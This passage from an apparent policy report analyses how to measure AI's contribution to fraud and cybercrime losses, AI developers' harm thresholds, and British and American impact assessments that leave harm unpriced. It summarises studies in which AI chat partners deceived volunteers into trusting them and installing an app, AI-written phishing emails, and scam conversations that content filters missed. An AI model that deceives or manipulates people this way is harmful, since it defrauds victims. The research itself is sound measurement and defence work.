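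A total can equal a high share of GDP and still be right, because GDP does not measure distress or unpaid time. Anderson's estimate for all American crime, which includes both, exceeds a fifth of GDP. Comparing a total with GDP is a much stronger check when the total is mostly money and lost production, because those losses should also appear in company accounts and insurance claims.

Another check is to work out how many victims a total implies. People who complained to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of about $20,700. At that average, losses of $9.5 trillion would require about 460 million victims a year, or one adult in twelve worldwide. Analysts can also compare losses with spending on protection. Firms and governments spend about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, so the same total would mean that they spend $1 on protection for every $48 lost. That is possible, but they would be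 passing up enormous savings.

Readers of a survey should check the number of victims, and the median loss as well as the mean. Florêncio and Herley note that average household wealth in the United States is about four times the median, a gap large enough that researchers need special samples of rich households to measure the average. In older FBI complaint data, the average loss was nearly ten times the median ($5,580 against $575), so a small number of complaints accounted for most of the money. Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any estimate that lacks a median or a similar measure. That rule may be too strict for a regulator with nothing better, but an estimate without a median needs a much wider range around it.

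Finally, readers can check whether a total's citations lead to a described calculation. The citations for the $250 billion figure never do. Those for Deloitte's $40 billion soon lead to one, which is based on scores that Deloitte's staff gave to 26 types of fraud.

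## How much of the harm is due to AI

A regulator cannot tell from a sound total for fraud or cybercrime how much of the harm AI caused. People use "AI fraud" for three different amounts: all fraud in which an offender used AI, the part of that fraud that would not have happened without AI, and the change in total fraud once AI's other effects are included. Figures for a hypothetical country show how much these amounts can differ.

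Fraud there costs £505 million a year. Fraudsters use AI in scams that cost £100 million, but they would still have taken £70 million from such scams without it. Some of them used to commit card fraud, which has fallen by £10 million since they switched. Banks use AI to spot suspicious payments, which prevents another £15 million of fraud.

| | Without any AI | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Scams in which fraudsters now use AI | £70 million | £100 million |
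| Other fraud | £430 million | £405 million |
| Total | £500 million | £505 million |

*AI-present harm* is all harm in which an offender used AI. *Gross uplift* is the part of that harm that offenders would not have caused without AI. *Net uplift* is total harm now minus total harm in a world without AI.

$$\text{AI-present harm} = \sum_k a_k L_k$$

$$\text{gross uplift} = \sum_k a_k\,(L_k - L_k^0)$$

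$$\text{net uplift} = \text{gross uplift} - S - D$$

Here *k* indexes incidents, *L* is the loss from each one, and *a* is 1 if the offender used AI and 0 if not. *L⁰* is the loss the offender would have caused through the same type of crime without AI. *S* is the fall in other crimes as offenders switch away from them, and *D* is the harm AI-based defences prevent. A full account would also subtract the cost of those defences from *D*.

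In the example, AI-present harm is £100 million, gross uplift is £30 million and net uplift is £5 million. If the banks' software prevented £30 million of fraud instead of £15 million, net uplift would be minus £10 million. AI would then have reduced fraud overall, even though fraudsters used it in a fifth of the remaining fraud.

The relevant amount depends on the decision. A rule that kept AI from fraudsters but left the banks' software alone would save £20 million, because the extra £30 million of scams would stop but £10 million of card fraud would return. A ban that also covered the banks would save only £5 million. No rule would save the £100 million that a news report would probably give as the cost of AI fraud.

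*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses the term "marginal risk" for threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional methods, a concept close to gross uplift. It examines defences separately and then assesses whether attackers or defenders gain more.

Net uplift includes some effects that don't appear in victims' losses. For example, Lukosiute and colleagues point out that gangs might want fewer trafficked workers if AI could run scams more cheaply, or more of them if AI made each worker more productive.

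### Why labels on complaints do not measure uplift

Counting complaints that mention AI, as the FBI now does, measures at best the AI-present harm. Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads threat intelligence at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, expects virtually all scams to use some AI before long (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). If she is right, AI-present harm will soon nearly equal the total harm from fraud and will not measure how much of that harm AI added.

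Victims' accounts are also unreliable evidence of whether AI was involved. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 volunteers exchanged text messages for a week with two partners, without being told that one was an AI. Some briefly doubted the AI partner, but nearly all of them decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, probably because they reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away.

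A fraud victim may reinterpret events in the same way even when the fraudster was human. A complaint form with the question "Could AI have been involved?" would therefore produce more reports of AI involvement, both correct and mistaken, even if crime did not change.

Both kinds of error affect the labelled share of losses. Let *p* be the true share of losses that involved AI, *s* the share of those losses where the victim mentions it, and *f* the share of other losses where the victim mentions it wrongly. Then

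$$\text{labelled share} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The share of losses labelled as AI-related in the FBI's 2025 data, 4.3%, is consistent with very different true shares, depending on how accurately victims identify AI. If victims recognise AI in 10% of cases and wrongly suspect it in 2% of the others, the true share is about 29%, or $6 billion. If they recognise it in half of cases and wrongly suspect it in 4% of the others, the true share is under 1%, or about $140 million.

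News reports have treated the label as much more certain than it is. PPC Land, a marketing news site, wrote that the FBI's report "isolates the financial toll" of AI tools. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million of labelled investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

### Baseline times uplift

Analysts can avoid labels by estimating the harm expected without AI and multiplying it by the proportion that AI adds:

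$$\text{harm added by AI} = B \times u$$

*B* is the baseline and *u* is the uplift as a percentage. Lukosiute and colleagues set *B* at $500 billion a year, their estimate of the cost of cybercrime based on victim surveys and security spending. They do not estimate *u*. An uplift of 20% would add $100 billion a year, 2% $10 billion, and 0.2% $1 billion.

The baseline estimate has a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the same amount of added harm would be a much larger share of the total at the low end than at the high end.

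| If the true baseline is | $100 billion more is | $10 billion more is | $1 billion more is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| $500 billion | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

An extra $100 billion would double the yearly cost of cybercrime if the true total is at the low end of the interval ($100 billion), but would raise it by only a tenth if the total is at the high end ($1 trillion). Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that yearly totals are too uncertain to show AI's effect.

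An error that repeats every year cancels out when analysts compare one year with the next, so a wide interval around total losses does not by itself rule out detecting an uplift from AI. If a survey always found half of all losses, a 20% rise would still appear as a 20% rise. The harder problem is that losses also change a lot for other reasons. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about a third in 2024 and by 26% in 2025. An uplift of 20% spread over three years would add only about 6% a year, and nobody can observe the same three years without AI.

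The baseline may also include some AI-enabled harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the $500 billion as a baseline without AI, but the portion for businesses is based on a 2025 survey, and offenders were already using AI by then. The uplift is therefore partly added to harm that AI had already caused. This matters little if AI's earlier contribution was a few percent, and much more if it was large.

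AI can increase harm without creating a new kind of crime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats the expected harm from each type of attack as the product of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. If AI raised each of these by 10%, total harm would rise by 33%.

### Damage thresholds

Several AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards when their models could cause severe harm, and some policies and laws express that harm in monetary terms.

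| Source | Level of harm | Equivalent uplift on $500 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Hundreds of billions" of dollars | 40% or more, read literally |
| Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | A similar level, which later versions dropped | 40% or more |
| xAI's risk framework | $1 billion | 0.2% |
| California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 0.2%, but only if one incident caused it |
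| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Additional harm "at severe scale", with no amount | Unknown |

Lukosiute and colleagues emphasise 20% because they use $100 billion as the level that companies commonly cite. Only Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is explicitly defined relative to a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, so a model could cross them without causing any uplift, for example if criminals already had equally good tools.

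The comparison with SB 53 is loose because the 0.2% is a yearly total across many crimes, while the law concerns a single incident. For this reason, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. The law also penalises a developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, not for causing $1 billion in harm.

Suppose AI leads to 100,000 extra scams a year that cost $10,000 each. Together they cost as much as one cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property, but only the cyberattack would meet the SB 53 definition. In a social cost estimate the two count equally, and the scams may count for more once the victims' distress is included.

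Lukosiute and colleagues argue that policies designed around single disasters may miss the larger problem. The 2017 WannaCry attack, one of the most damaging on record, cost at most about $10 billion, a fiftieth of their estimate for a year of cybercrime. Some policies are designed around disasters far larger than any yet experienced. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid.

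There are also reasons to treat one disaster differently from many small crimes. A disaster can overwhelm emergency services and repair crews, and it happens too fast for anyone to add safeguards, whereas scams accumulate slowly enough for banks and regulators to respond. Almost any useful communication technology would also exceed a threshold of $1 billion a year for small harms, since telephones and email surely add more than that to fraud. Nobody could tell whether AI had crossed this threshold, because $1 billion is between 0.1% and 1% of the baseline.

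Leaving out small harms seems worse, though, because a company could then ignore a $100 billion increase in harm as long as no single crime was large. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess. Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include many smaller attacks that AI has multiplied. But "sophisticated" is a poor description of ordinary scams, which probably make up much of the total harm.

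One proposal is for a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists to judge how much AI has increased the damage from each major type of crime. The panel would use signs such as AI-generated code in malware, discussions on criminal forums and changes in how many people fraud gangs employ. It might conclude, for example, that AI had raised the damage from one type of crime by 20%. This looks more practical than a threshold based on a world total, but the panel would need better evidence than researchers have produced so far.

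### Trials of AI-written scams

Controlled trials come closest to measuring a counterfactual, because researchers can give people the same experience with and without AI. Gressel and colleagues had AI and human partners follow a similar week-long plan for building trust with volunteers. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% and the human partners 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI than in the human partners.

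With 22 volunteers, the difference is about ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers expect real scammers to do better. Agreeing to install a free app is also much easier than agreeing to send someone your savings.

Selection also affects the result. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study withdrew, and the researchers had asked everyone to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The trial measures success only among people who are already talking, but most people who receive a message from a stranger never reply. The volunteers, however, were probably better at spotting online deception than typical victims, which would understate the danger.

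*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written phishing emails with real ones from an archive kept by APWG, an industry group. Participants found the AI-written emails less suspicious, but such archives tend to contain emails that somebody recognised and reported. The most convincing human-written emails may never reach them, so the comparison favours the AI. The participants who rated the AI-written emails also scored slightly lower on phishing knowledge (0.51 against 0.58), which could have made them less suspicious. The study measured opinions of the emails rather than financial losses.

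To turn a trial into an uplift for the whole baseline, an analyst needs to know how much of the harm comes from that type of crime:

$$u = \sum_i w_i\,(m_i - 1)$$

*w* is the share of baseline harm that crime type *i* causes, and *m* is the factor by which AI multiplies that harm. The trial's ratio of 46% to 18% is about 2.5. If AI multiplied losses by 2.5 for a crime that makes up 5% of the baseline, the total uplift would be 7.5%, or $37.5 billion a year on the GovAI baseline.

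But persuading someone to install an app is only one step toward a loss. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, mostly trafficked workers, and found that the operations already used AI widely. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did conversation work that AI could take over. Senior staff handled the final stage, in which victims hand over money, and the researchers expect people to keep doing that work. If senior staff can deal with only so many victims, AI that is better at conversation will mainly save the gang wages. If a quarter of the improvement reached the final payment, the uplift in the example would be about 1.9%, or $9.4 billion.

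### Scam operations with and without AI tools

Researchers can compare actual losses using payments recorded on public blockchains. Burns Koven reports that scams with traceable payments to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for scams without such payments. The scams with these payments also had a median daily revenue of $4,838, compared with $518, and received about nine times as many payments a day.

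Large, professional gangs are more likely to buy AI tools, so the 4.5-fold difference between scams with and without AI doesn't measure how much AI increases profits. If a gang would have taken $3 million without AI and took $3.2 million with it, AI increased its takings by 7%, but the gang would appear in these figures as 4.5 times as successful as the average scam without AI. Comparisons for other purchases in the same testimony show how strong this selection effect can be.

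| What the operation bought | Revenue compared with other scams |
|---|---|
| AI tools | 4.5 times as much |
| Social media accounts in bulk | 238 times as much |
| Phishing kits, which are ready-made tools for fake websites and messages | 688 times as much |

Most of the 688-fold difference in income between gangs that buy phishing kits and gangs that don't must come from the kind of gang that buys one, rather than the kit itself. Some of the income difference associated with AI probably also comes from the kind of gang that uses it.

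Another error works in the opposite direction and narrows the gap. Many gangs pay for AI through ordinary channels that Chainalysis cannot see, so the group "without AI" includes AI users. A better study would follow each gang before and after its first AI purchase and compare it with similar gangs that had not bought any AI tools. Even that could mislead if gangs buy AI tools when their business is already growing.

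Total takings provide a rough check. Chainalysis estimates that cryptocurrency scams took more than $12 billion in each of the past five years and about $17 billion in 2025. The total has therefore grown by less than 42% from its lowest year, including any growth not due to AI. If AI had multiplied takings 4.5 times for a large share of gangs, the total would have grown much more, unless takings from other scams had collapsed.

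### Expert estimates

Where there are no trials or records, researchers ask experts for estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of cyberattack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, with and without AI. They estimated that AI already raised expected harm in seven of the nine, most of all in phishing by amateurs, and found that no single factor explained the increases.

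Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, but only nine agreed to take part. Those nine estimated just one type of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. People who think AI is a serious threat may have been more willing to participate. For the other eight types of attack, the researchers relied on a language model instructed to answer as five different experts.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware case. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. We don't know which group was more accurate, so the results for the other eight types could be too low, or the human estimate for ransomware could be too high.

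AI appeared to reduce harm in two cases, espionage by highly capable states and ransomware against large companies, but the reduction may be partly an artefact. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline's, which removed some rare, very costly outcomes from the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

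The estimates also go out of date quickly. They reflect AI systems from October 2025, when the best model solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a test of hacking skills. By July 2026, the best model solved about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Murray and colleagues estimated that the harm would be significantly higher if AI could solve every task in their tests.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it through a public service. That is a 13.6% uplift on the $500 billion baseline. Safeguards would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm down to $1 billion a year.

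These numbers are calculated from assumptions. The paper sets the number of attacks and the chances of success for each type of crime so that the harm without AI adds up to $500 billion, and it describes the remaining inputs as illustrative. The added harm would be $13.6 billion with a baseline of $100 billion and $136 billion with a baseline of $1 trillion.

### Gains to defenders

The $67.9 billion estimate is of gross uplift, because it assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. About $49.7 billion of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders already use AI widely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore shows how the estimate changes if better defence cancels part of this uplift.

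| Share of the added harm from common crimes that defence cancels | Total added harm |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

Even if defence cancelled all of the added harm from common crimes, $18.3 billion would remain from more skilled attackers. But this calculation counts defence only against the harm that AI adds. The same defences also work against crimes that existed before AI, such as the card fraud in the invented country. If they reduced the original $500 billion by 14%, net uplift would be about zero.

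Evidence on the size of this gain is thin, although some comes from randomised trials. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested an AI system that helps security analysts decide which reported emails are dangerous. Each of 167 analysts reviewed 25 emails. One group worked through them in random order. Another worked in an order chosen by the AI, without being told so, and the rest also saw the AI's verdicts and reasons. Comparing the groups shows how much of the gain in efficiency comes from the order and how much from the verdicts.

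This design is much cleaner than the comparison of scam gangs because access to the AI was randomized. The emails were still a selected sample, since all of them came from a pool that Microsoft employees had reported. A dangerous email that nobody noticed would never reach an analyst, with or without AI. The system saves time mainly by moving harmless emails out of the way, so it saves less when a larger share of the emails is dangerous. If AI helps criminals send more phishing emails, it also reduces the benefit of this defence, so estimates of uplift and offset should not treat them as independent.

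Faster analysts do not necessarily reduce losses, either. To convert the time saved into money, a company would need to know how many more frauds the analysts stop with it. Current defences may not help at all against some crimes. Gressel and colleagues ran scam conversations through widely used content filters, which detected none of them, probably because each message looks friendly and harmless on its own.

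Lukosiute and colleagues add that the gains will probably be uneven. Large companies and rich countries buy most security products, while small firms, hospitals, public agencies and poorer countries may get little benefit. Suppose AI reduced losses at well-defended organisations by $30 billion a year and raised them by $25 billion everywhere else. A regulator who saw only the net uplift of minus $5 billion would conclude that AI had made people safer. Reporting the two amounts separately would show who needs protection.

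## Impact assessments that leave the harm unpriced

Most official assessments of AI rules contain no estimate of the harm the rules would prevent. Officials estimate the cost to companies, courts and prisons, describe the harm in words, and add up the numbers they have. The total is nearly always negative because it leaves out the main benefit.

### Britain's 2023 assessment of AI regulation

In March 2023 the British government proposed that existing regulators should apply a common set of principles to AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three ways of regulating AI against making no change. Its figures cover ten years in 2019 prices, and the yearly costs leave out small start-up costs.

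| Option | Cost a year | Priced benefit a year | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators follow the principles voluntarily | £23.7m | £4.3m | −£167.6m |
| Existing regulators must consider the principles, with central support (the preferred option) | £44.8m | £4.3m | −£351.1m |
| A central AI regulator enforces rules modelled on the draft EU AI Act | £888.1m | £6.7m | −£7,510.1m |

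The priced benefit is extra profit for AI companies. DSIT reasoned that people would trust AI more if the government regulated it, and would then buy more of it. For the first two options, the calculation for 2023 is

$$0.05 \times 40\% \times 0.12 \times £11{,}232\text{m} \times 10\% = £2.7\text{m}$$

The 0.05 is the rise in trust that experts expected, on a five-point scale. The 40% reflects a judgement that two of the five kinds of risk that worry buyers are relevant to AI regulation. The 0.12, taken from a study of online shopping, converts lower perceived risk into a stronger intention to buy. The last two numbers are the AI industry's revenue and its assumed profit margin. Greater willingness to share data adds another £0.1 million. DSIT rated its confidence in both the 0.05 and the 0.12 red, the lowest rating available.

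The assessment "does not monetise any other benefits", so protecting someone from fraud or discrimination adds nothing to the total. If a rule bans an AI system because it is harmful, the seller's lost profit counts as a cost, but ending the harm counts as zero. By this method, a ban on any profitable product would fail a cost-benefit test, including a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures. Even economists who would count an offender's gain as a benefit would subtract the victim's loss.

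DSIT explained that the risks depend heavily on context and that the literature has no monetary values for many of the harms, such as bias. That may be fair for bias, but the Home Office had already published unit costs for fraud and cybercrime.

The evidence for the costs was not much better. DSIT assumed that 80% of Britain's 3,269 AI companies would act on the preferred option, along with 10% of the 431,671 other businesses that use AI. It also assumed that each would bear at most a tenth of the compliance costs of the EU's law. DSIT's table lists the source for each assumption as "No evidence to support this estimate". When DSIT varied only the share of firms that would act, the result for the central regulator ranged from −£4.4 billion to −£10.5 billion.

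DSIT was open about this. It included weak numbers in the consultation document to show how it planned to quantify the effects later. But it accepted unsupported assumptions only when estimating the costs, not the harms.

### Benefits that DSIT calculated but left out

The assessment does contain a rough price for one harm, in a case study on discrimination. A 2018 study put the cost of workplace discrimination to the British economy at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that cost, and regulation made discrimination by AI 10% less likely, the benefit would be £127 million, which DSIT rounds to about £100 million.

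If that saving recurred every year, the preferred option's net present value would rise from −£351 million to about +£500 million. If it happened only once, the net present value would still be negative. DSIT could not tell which was right, because the 2018 study was no longer online and the period it covered was unclear. The £127 billion figure is also somewhat suspect, since it was about 6% of Britain's output that year.

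DSIT made a similar estimate for the benefit of clearer rules. An earlier forecast put British spending on AI in 2025 at £119 billion in the central case and £139 billion in the optimistic one. DSIT assumed that better regulation might deliver 10% to 20% of the difference, or £2 billion to £4 billion a year. This is spending, not benefit, and some of it would come from other parts of the economy. But at the 10% profit margin used elsewhere in the assessment, it would mean £200 million to £400 million of profit a year, at least four times the preferred option's cost. DSIT left this estimate out of the total too.

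### What the consultants could price

The government had commissioned research to support the assessment. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) models a central regulator and a set of changes to existing regulation. It covers four effects on AI companies: bans, compliance costs, customers' trust, and investors' uncertainty. It also includes the cost to government and to firms outside the AI industry that build their own systems.

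Harms such as discrimination and social manipulation appear only in the written part of the study, because Frontier concluded that nobody could yet quantify the benefits of preventing them. In its model, bans reduced the value of the AI market much more than any other measure did. Frontier also describes bans as the main tool for preventing harm, so the measure with the largest modelled loss is probably also the one that prevents the most harm.

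Frontier Economics warned readers against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone. It also thought its cost estimates might be too low, because the model left out lost productivity in other industries and lost research. The unpriced effects therefore include costs as well as harms.

The study behind the EU's AI Act, by the Brussels research institute CEPS and others, had likewise priced compliance but discussed harm to people's safety and rights in words. DSIT cites the study's estimate that compliance would cost €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025. That is about €4 to €7 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, but the study did not estimate what each would gain.

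DSIT also took its £37,000 compliance cost for a high-risk system from the EU study. Once one government has paid for a cost estimate, others can adapt it cheaply, but British officials had no European estimate of harm to use.

### Working out how much harm a rule must prevent

When only the costs have a price, officials can still use break-even analysis and ask whether a rule is likely to prevent enough harm to pay for itself:

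$$\text{harm to prevent} = C - B \qquad\quad \text{incidents to prevent} = \frac{C - B}{u} \qquad\quad \text{share to prevent} = \frac{C - B}{H}$$

*C* is the rule's yearly cost, *B* the yearly benefits that already have a price, *u* the cost of one incident, and *H* the total yearly harm that the rule might reduce.

The preferred option costs £44.8 million a year and has £4.3 million of priced benefits, so it breaks even if it prevents about £41 million of harm a year. The central regulator would have to prevent about £881 million a year. Calculating from the net present values, which include start-up costs and discounting, gives nearly the same results (£41 million and £873 million).

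For scale, Cornwell and Watkins estimate that fraud in England and Wales costs £14.4 billion a year. Prices rose by roughly a fifth between 2019 and their price year, so the next table raises the thresholds by that much. The table values each fraud prevented at £2,610, the saving calculated in the first section.

| Option | Harm to prevent each year, 2023–24 prices | Equivalent number of average frauds against individuals | Share of all fraud |
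|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary principles | £23m | 8,900 | 0.2% |
| Duty to consider the principles | £49m | 18,600 | 0.3% |
| Central regulator | £1,058m | 405,000 | 7.3% |

On these figures, the preferred option would need to stop only about one in 170 of the roughly 3.2 million frauds against individuals each year to break even. But the rule concerns AI, so the comparison should include only the fraud that AI causes, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

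| If AI causes this share of fraud | Yearly harm from AI-caused fraud | Share the preferred option must prevent | Share the central regulator must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £144m | 34% | 735% |
| 5% | £720m | 7% | 147% |
| 10% | £1,440m | 3% | 73% |
| 25% | £3,600m | 1% | 29% |

If AI causes 1% of fraud, the preferred option has to prevent a third of that fraud to cover its cost, which is a large reduction to expect from a set of principles. The central regulator could cover its cost by preventing fraud alone only if AI caused more than 7% of all fraud.

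The result therefore depends on which total the analyst chooses, and an official could make a rule look cheap by comparing its cost with a large enough harm. Adding the government research's figure of £14.7 billion a year for significant cyberattacks to the fraud total would halve every percentage in the first of these two tables without making any option more effective.

Break-even analysis also cannot show whether the rule would work. DSIT's options apply to companies that build or use AI in the open, and a voice-cloning gang based abroad will ignore British principles. The options might do more about discrimination by employers and lenders, for which DSIT cites tribunal awards for injury to feelings, from £900 for a minor episode to £42,900 for a very serious one. At £25,700 a case, the bottom of the range for serious violations, the preferred option would break even if it prevented about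 1,600 cases a year. The central regulator would have to prevent about 34,000, and nobody has estimated how many such cases AI causes.

The threshold is also uncertain because the costs are uncertain. Under DSIT's low and high assumptions about how many firms would act, the preferred option has to prevent between £30 million and £60 million of harm a year in 2019 prices, and the central regulator between £0.5 billion and £1.2 billion.

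Break-even analysis is more useful for comparing options. After priced benefits, the central regulator costs £841 million a year more than the preferred option, so it is the better choice only if it prevents at least that much more harm. DSIT expected it to prevent more, rating the reduction in harm "medium" for the preferred option and relatively high for the central regulator. But without a price on that difference, readers cannot tell whether it is worth £841 million a year.

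### New criminal offences

British impact assessments for new offences have the same gap. A new offence costs the government money because police investigate more cases, courts hear more trials and prisons hold more people. The benefit is that it deters some people, but officials rarely have the data to estimate how many.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, assessed a new set of offences on taking and sharing intimate images without consent in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022). At the time, the offence of sharing private sexual images did not cover deepfakes or "nudified" photographs. The assessment gives a net value of −£26.1 million over ten years, which consists entirely of the costs of prosecutions, prison places and legal aid. It lists the benefits as "n/a", although the paper describes victims with depression and post-traumatic stress disorder and reports of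 attempted suicide.

These offences cost about £3.1 million a year. At roughly £5,100 per victim, the figure for a sexual deepfake in the section on distress, they would break even by preventing the abuse of about 600 people a year. That seems achievable for a crime this common. The Law Commission cites a survey by Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, in which one adult in 14 had experienced threats to share their intimate images. That is about 3.6 million of the roughly 50 million people aged 16 or over. The Commission's figure of 4.4 million is what one would get by including children in the population.

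The next two papers accompanied the Crime and Policing Bill. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) assesses seven criminal law measures and gives a result of −£97.0 million, again with no priced benefits. None of the measures concerns images made with AI. The one on intimate images covers taking real pictures without consent or installing equipment to do so, and the others deal with matters such as drink spiking and child abduction.

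The Home Office's *Economic Note 1008* covers four measures against child sexual abuse online, two of which concern AI. One makes it an offence to create, possess or distribute AI models adapted to produce abuse images, and the other bans guidance on making such images with AI. The remaining two deal with people who run abuse websites and with searches of phones at the border. The four measures together are estimated to cost £28 million to £88 million, with a central estimate of £56 million, but this combined figure doesn't show how much the two AI offences cost. The note puts no monetary value on any of the benefits.

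The same note does price some benefits. Its central estimate is that changes to how police manage registered sex offenders will bring £7.8 million in benefits, not including better protection of the public. The note also estimates that a change to stalking orders will save the government £21.9 million.

### How the method treats a law that police use

These papers put no monetary value on deterrence, so a law looks worse the more police use it. The UK government's 2023 *Impact assessment* of an earlier set of criminal law measures puts their cost at £81.9 million, mostly for police to investigate an extra 3,950 to 4,900 cases a year at about £1,500 each. The measures would appear to cost much less if police did not enforce them.

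The Ministry of Justice expects its seven measures to add about 5,000 recorded crimes a year, leading to more than 400 prosecutions and 300 convictions. The measures would cost £9.7 million a year, or £1,940 per recorded crime. If an offence of making sexual deepfakes cost the same per recorded crime, and sparing each victim was worth £5,100, it would break even by deterring 38 cases for every 100 that police recorded.

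This is only an illustration, because the £1,940 is an average over seven very different measures. Unlike "n/a", it gives officials something to investigate. For example, they could survey people about whether they had made such images before and after the law changed, although few might admit it.

Criminal law also has purposes other than deterrence. A victim may value a conviction even if it deters nobody, and Parliament may want to state that an act is wrong. Officials could in principle price these benefits using willingness to pay, but these papers contain no such estimates.

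### Where the deepfake offence went

The British government had planned to put the offence of making a sexual deepfake in the Crime and Policing Bill but moved it to the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that it would pass sooner. Part 7 of the resulting act, titled *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. Requesting such an image is also an offence. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the offences came into force on 6 February 2026.

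The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2024) estimates the net present value of the whole law at +£10.6 billion. Nearly all of the priced benefits come from sources such as lower compliance costs, higher productivity and a map of underground pipes and cables. The assessment prices the extra work for the criminal justice system but leaves the matching benefit, "Strengthen the Criminal Law", unpriced.

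| Paper | What in it concerns AI | Result | Priced benefit of the offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Commission, 2022 | Deepfakes and nudified images, among the gaps in the law | −£26.1m | None |
| Ministry of Justice, 2025 | Nothing | −£97.0m | None |
| *Economic Note 1008*, 2025, online abuse measures | Two of four measures | Cost of £56m | None |
| Data act | Making or requesting a sexual deepfake | +£10,604m for the whole act | None |

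The deepfake offence would have made the Crime and Policing Bill's negative total slightly more negative if it had stayed there, but it is now part of the data act's large positive total. Even if the offence cost as much as all seven of the Ministry of Justice's measures combined, it would lower the act's total by less than 1%. The sign of the total therefore doesn't show whether the offence is worthwhile.

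The deepfake offence also received no outside review. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the government's impact assessments, rated the October 2024 version fit for purpose, but Parliament added the offence later. The web page for the final version, *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), states that the committee has not reviewed that version.

Parliament gave people accused of making a sexual deepfake a defence of "reasonable excuse". Within two years of the offence coming into force, ministers must publish a report on how that defence works, but the report doesn't have to cover how many deepfakes the law prevented.

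### American federal practice

Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued in 2003, tells American agencies how to handle harms they cannot price. It instructs them to discuss unpriced benefits alongside the priced ones and recommends break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis.

The Biden administration revised the circular in November 2023. It cut the main discount rate to 2%, from the 3% and 7% that agencies had used, and let them give extra weight to gains for people on low incomes. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version. Preventing $100 of harm ten years from now is worth $82 today at 2% but $51 at 7%, so the return to the old rates makes it harder to justify rules whose benefits take years to arrive.

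The same order told agencies to identify ten existing regulations to remove for each new one, and to keep the total cost of new regulations in the 2025 fiscal year well below zero. This budget counts only costs, so even a good estimate of the harm would not help a rule fit within it. A rule against AI fraud that cost $50 million and prevented $500 million of losses would use up as much of the budget as one that cost the same and prevented nothing.

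The best-known federal measure against cloned voices did not require a dollar estimate of the harm. In February 2024, soon after New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need consent to use them. Because the commission was interpreting an existing law, it did not have to show that the benefits of a new rule exceeded the costs.

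### Whether a rough price is better than a blank

Critics of unpriced harm argue that it tilts decisions against regulation. A minister who sees −£351.1 million on the first page may not read as far as the paragraphs on discrimination. The British review system has reinforced the practice of leaving harm unpriced. The *Online Safety Act 2023 RPC opinion* explains that the Regulatory Policy Committee bases its rating only on the estimate of direct costs to business and the quality of the analysis for small firms. A department could thus fail for pricing those costs badly, but not for omitting the harm.

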